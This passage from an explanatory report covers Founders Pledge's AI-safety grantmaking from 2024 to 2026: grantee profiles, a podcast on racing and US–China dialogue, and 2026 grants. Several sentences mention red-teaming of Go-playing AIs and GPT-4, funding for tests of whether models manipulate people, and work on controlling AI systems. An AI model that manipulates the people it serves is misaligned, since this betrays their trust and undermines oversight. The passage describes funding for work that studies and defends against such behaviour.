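Founders Pledge announced the four as promising organisations it had recently evaluated. It had already recommended the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in a profile published in August 2023, ten months before the report, so at least that choice did not originate with the report. The centre's work also extends well beyond AI. Founders Pledge's *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community* lists biosecurity and general risk management among the subjects on which the centre advises the UK government.

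The case for LawAI was that lawmakers lacked the legal expertise to write precise AI rules that could survive a court challenge. Founders Pledge's *Institute for Law & AI (LawAI)* also cites the influential policy jobs that some of its trainees later held, and says the institute could use much more money. LawAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records later growth from 20 to 28 core staff that year and 9.5 times as many applications for its seasonal research fellowship. Those figures show that the institute could expand and that lawyers wanted to work there, but not whether AI laws improved.

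Founders Pledge recommended the Effective Institutions Project partly because of its contacts. As far as Founders Pledge knew, no other organisation was trying to bring large mainstream donors together with the separate factions in AI funding. The project had helped run a workshop for funders who planned to give hundreds of millions of dollars to AI research and advocacy in 2024. As a hypothetical example, if the workshop improved how 1% of $200 million was spent, it would have affected $2 million. The workshop's actual effect is hard to check because the funders might have made the same choices without it.

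FAR AI had the most concrete results. Its researchers had found weaknesses in superhuman Go-playing AI systems and tested OpenAI's GPT-4 for faults. It had also brought Western and Chinese scientists together to discuss safety. Its need for small donors is less clear now. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, the group reported commitments of that size during 2025 from funders that included Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences. A new grant may still pay for something the large funders left out, but a donor should ask what the grant would fund.

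These profiles justify the choices by track record, neglected work and plans for growth. They don't include estimates of benefit per dollar like the one Barnes had made for the book grant at the Infrastructure Fund, so a donor can't use them to rank the four organisations.

### The podcast

In September 2024 Barnes discussed the report's subjects for more than an hour on the Future of Life Institute's podcast. The published summary lists the topics and their times, but not his answers. In the first nine minutes, the episode covers how world spending on AI capabilities compares with spending on safety. The summary gives no ratio, and any ratio would depend heavily on how the two categories are defined. For example, training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests is safety work, but it also makes businesses more willing to buy the product.

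The next 19 minutes of the conversation cover racing and whether "the classic story" about it is true, a question close to the one Barnett raised in June. The longest part, about 21 minutes, is on how governments are preparing for advanced AI. Shorter parts cover dialogue between the United States and China, coordination failures and global resilience.

Dialogue between the two countries matters because a race between states can have the same structure as a race between companies, and no higher authority can order both sides to slow down. Founders Pledge pays for informal meetings between current, former and likely future officials of rival powers, who can explore ideas there before their governments commit to anything. It estimates that such programmes involving the US receive only $1 million to $4 million a year from philanthropy. A single large gift could therefore change the field, although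 the total may be low partly because it is hard to show that a private conversation changed a government's decision.

The episode ends with a discussion of patient philanthropy. Barnes had represented Founders Pledge's patient fund the year before, but had since concluded that the dangers of AI were coming very soon. Donors can support both a patient fund and urgent work on AI, in case they are wrong about timing.

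### Founders Pledge's AI work in 2026

The earlier end of Barnes's 2024 forecast now looks more relevant than the later end. Founders Pledge says advanced AI is arriving sooner than expected. In its 2026 account of its grants, it describes Anthropic's Claude Mythos as able to break into computer networks on its own, faster and more reliably than most human specialists.

Governments have also done more since Barnes called them unprepared. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order for the US government to evaluate frontier models (the most capable ones) for cyber abilities before release, with up to 30 days of early access. The EU's AI Office was due to gain binding powers over such models that August. The American and British testing institutes still relied on voluntary cooperation. Founders Pledge thought all these bodies had too few people, so Barnes's point about capacity still applied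 even where governments had new powers.

Its grants in the first half of 2026 reflect this. Founders Pledge directed about $1.16 million to five AI projects, and nearly two-thirds of it went to testing AI systems:

- FAR.AI received $500,000 and Apart Research $200,000, to develop tests of whether models manipulate people. The EU's AI Office needed such tests to enforce its standards.
- The EvalEval Coalition received $63,000 for a public dashboard of test results. The same model can get different scores on the same test because researchers don't always record the conditions.
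- Future Matters, a Berlin non-profit, received $301,600 to help roughly 130 organisations share information and respond together to events such as a major model release.
- The Centre for Long-Term Resilience received $100,000 for polling and communications. Founders Pledge feared that weaker political support under the current British government could lead to the loss of safety institutions that had taken years to build.

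Two of the 2024 recommendations therefore received money again, but for different work. Barnes's report listed the Centre for Long-Term Resilience under global resilience, while the new grant was for defending existing institutions. Founders Pledge now organises its catastrophic-risk programme around cooperation between great powers, with AI safety and governance as one of four portfolios. It wants to fund evaluation and control of AI systems, exercises that prepare policymakers for advanced AI, and advocacy that can survive a change of government. Resilience came first in Barnes's 2024 list, but "cross-hazard resilience" now appears in the experimental portfolio, which suggests that it has become less prominent.

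In 2026, the American think tank IFP also recommended investing in AI resilience and in technology for verifying how companies and countries use their AI hardware. It proposed that philanthropists fund prizes for verification methods. Reliable verification would help with the racing problem, since each side could slow down and check that the other had done the same.
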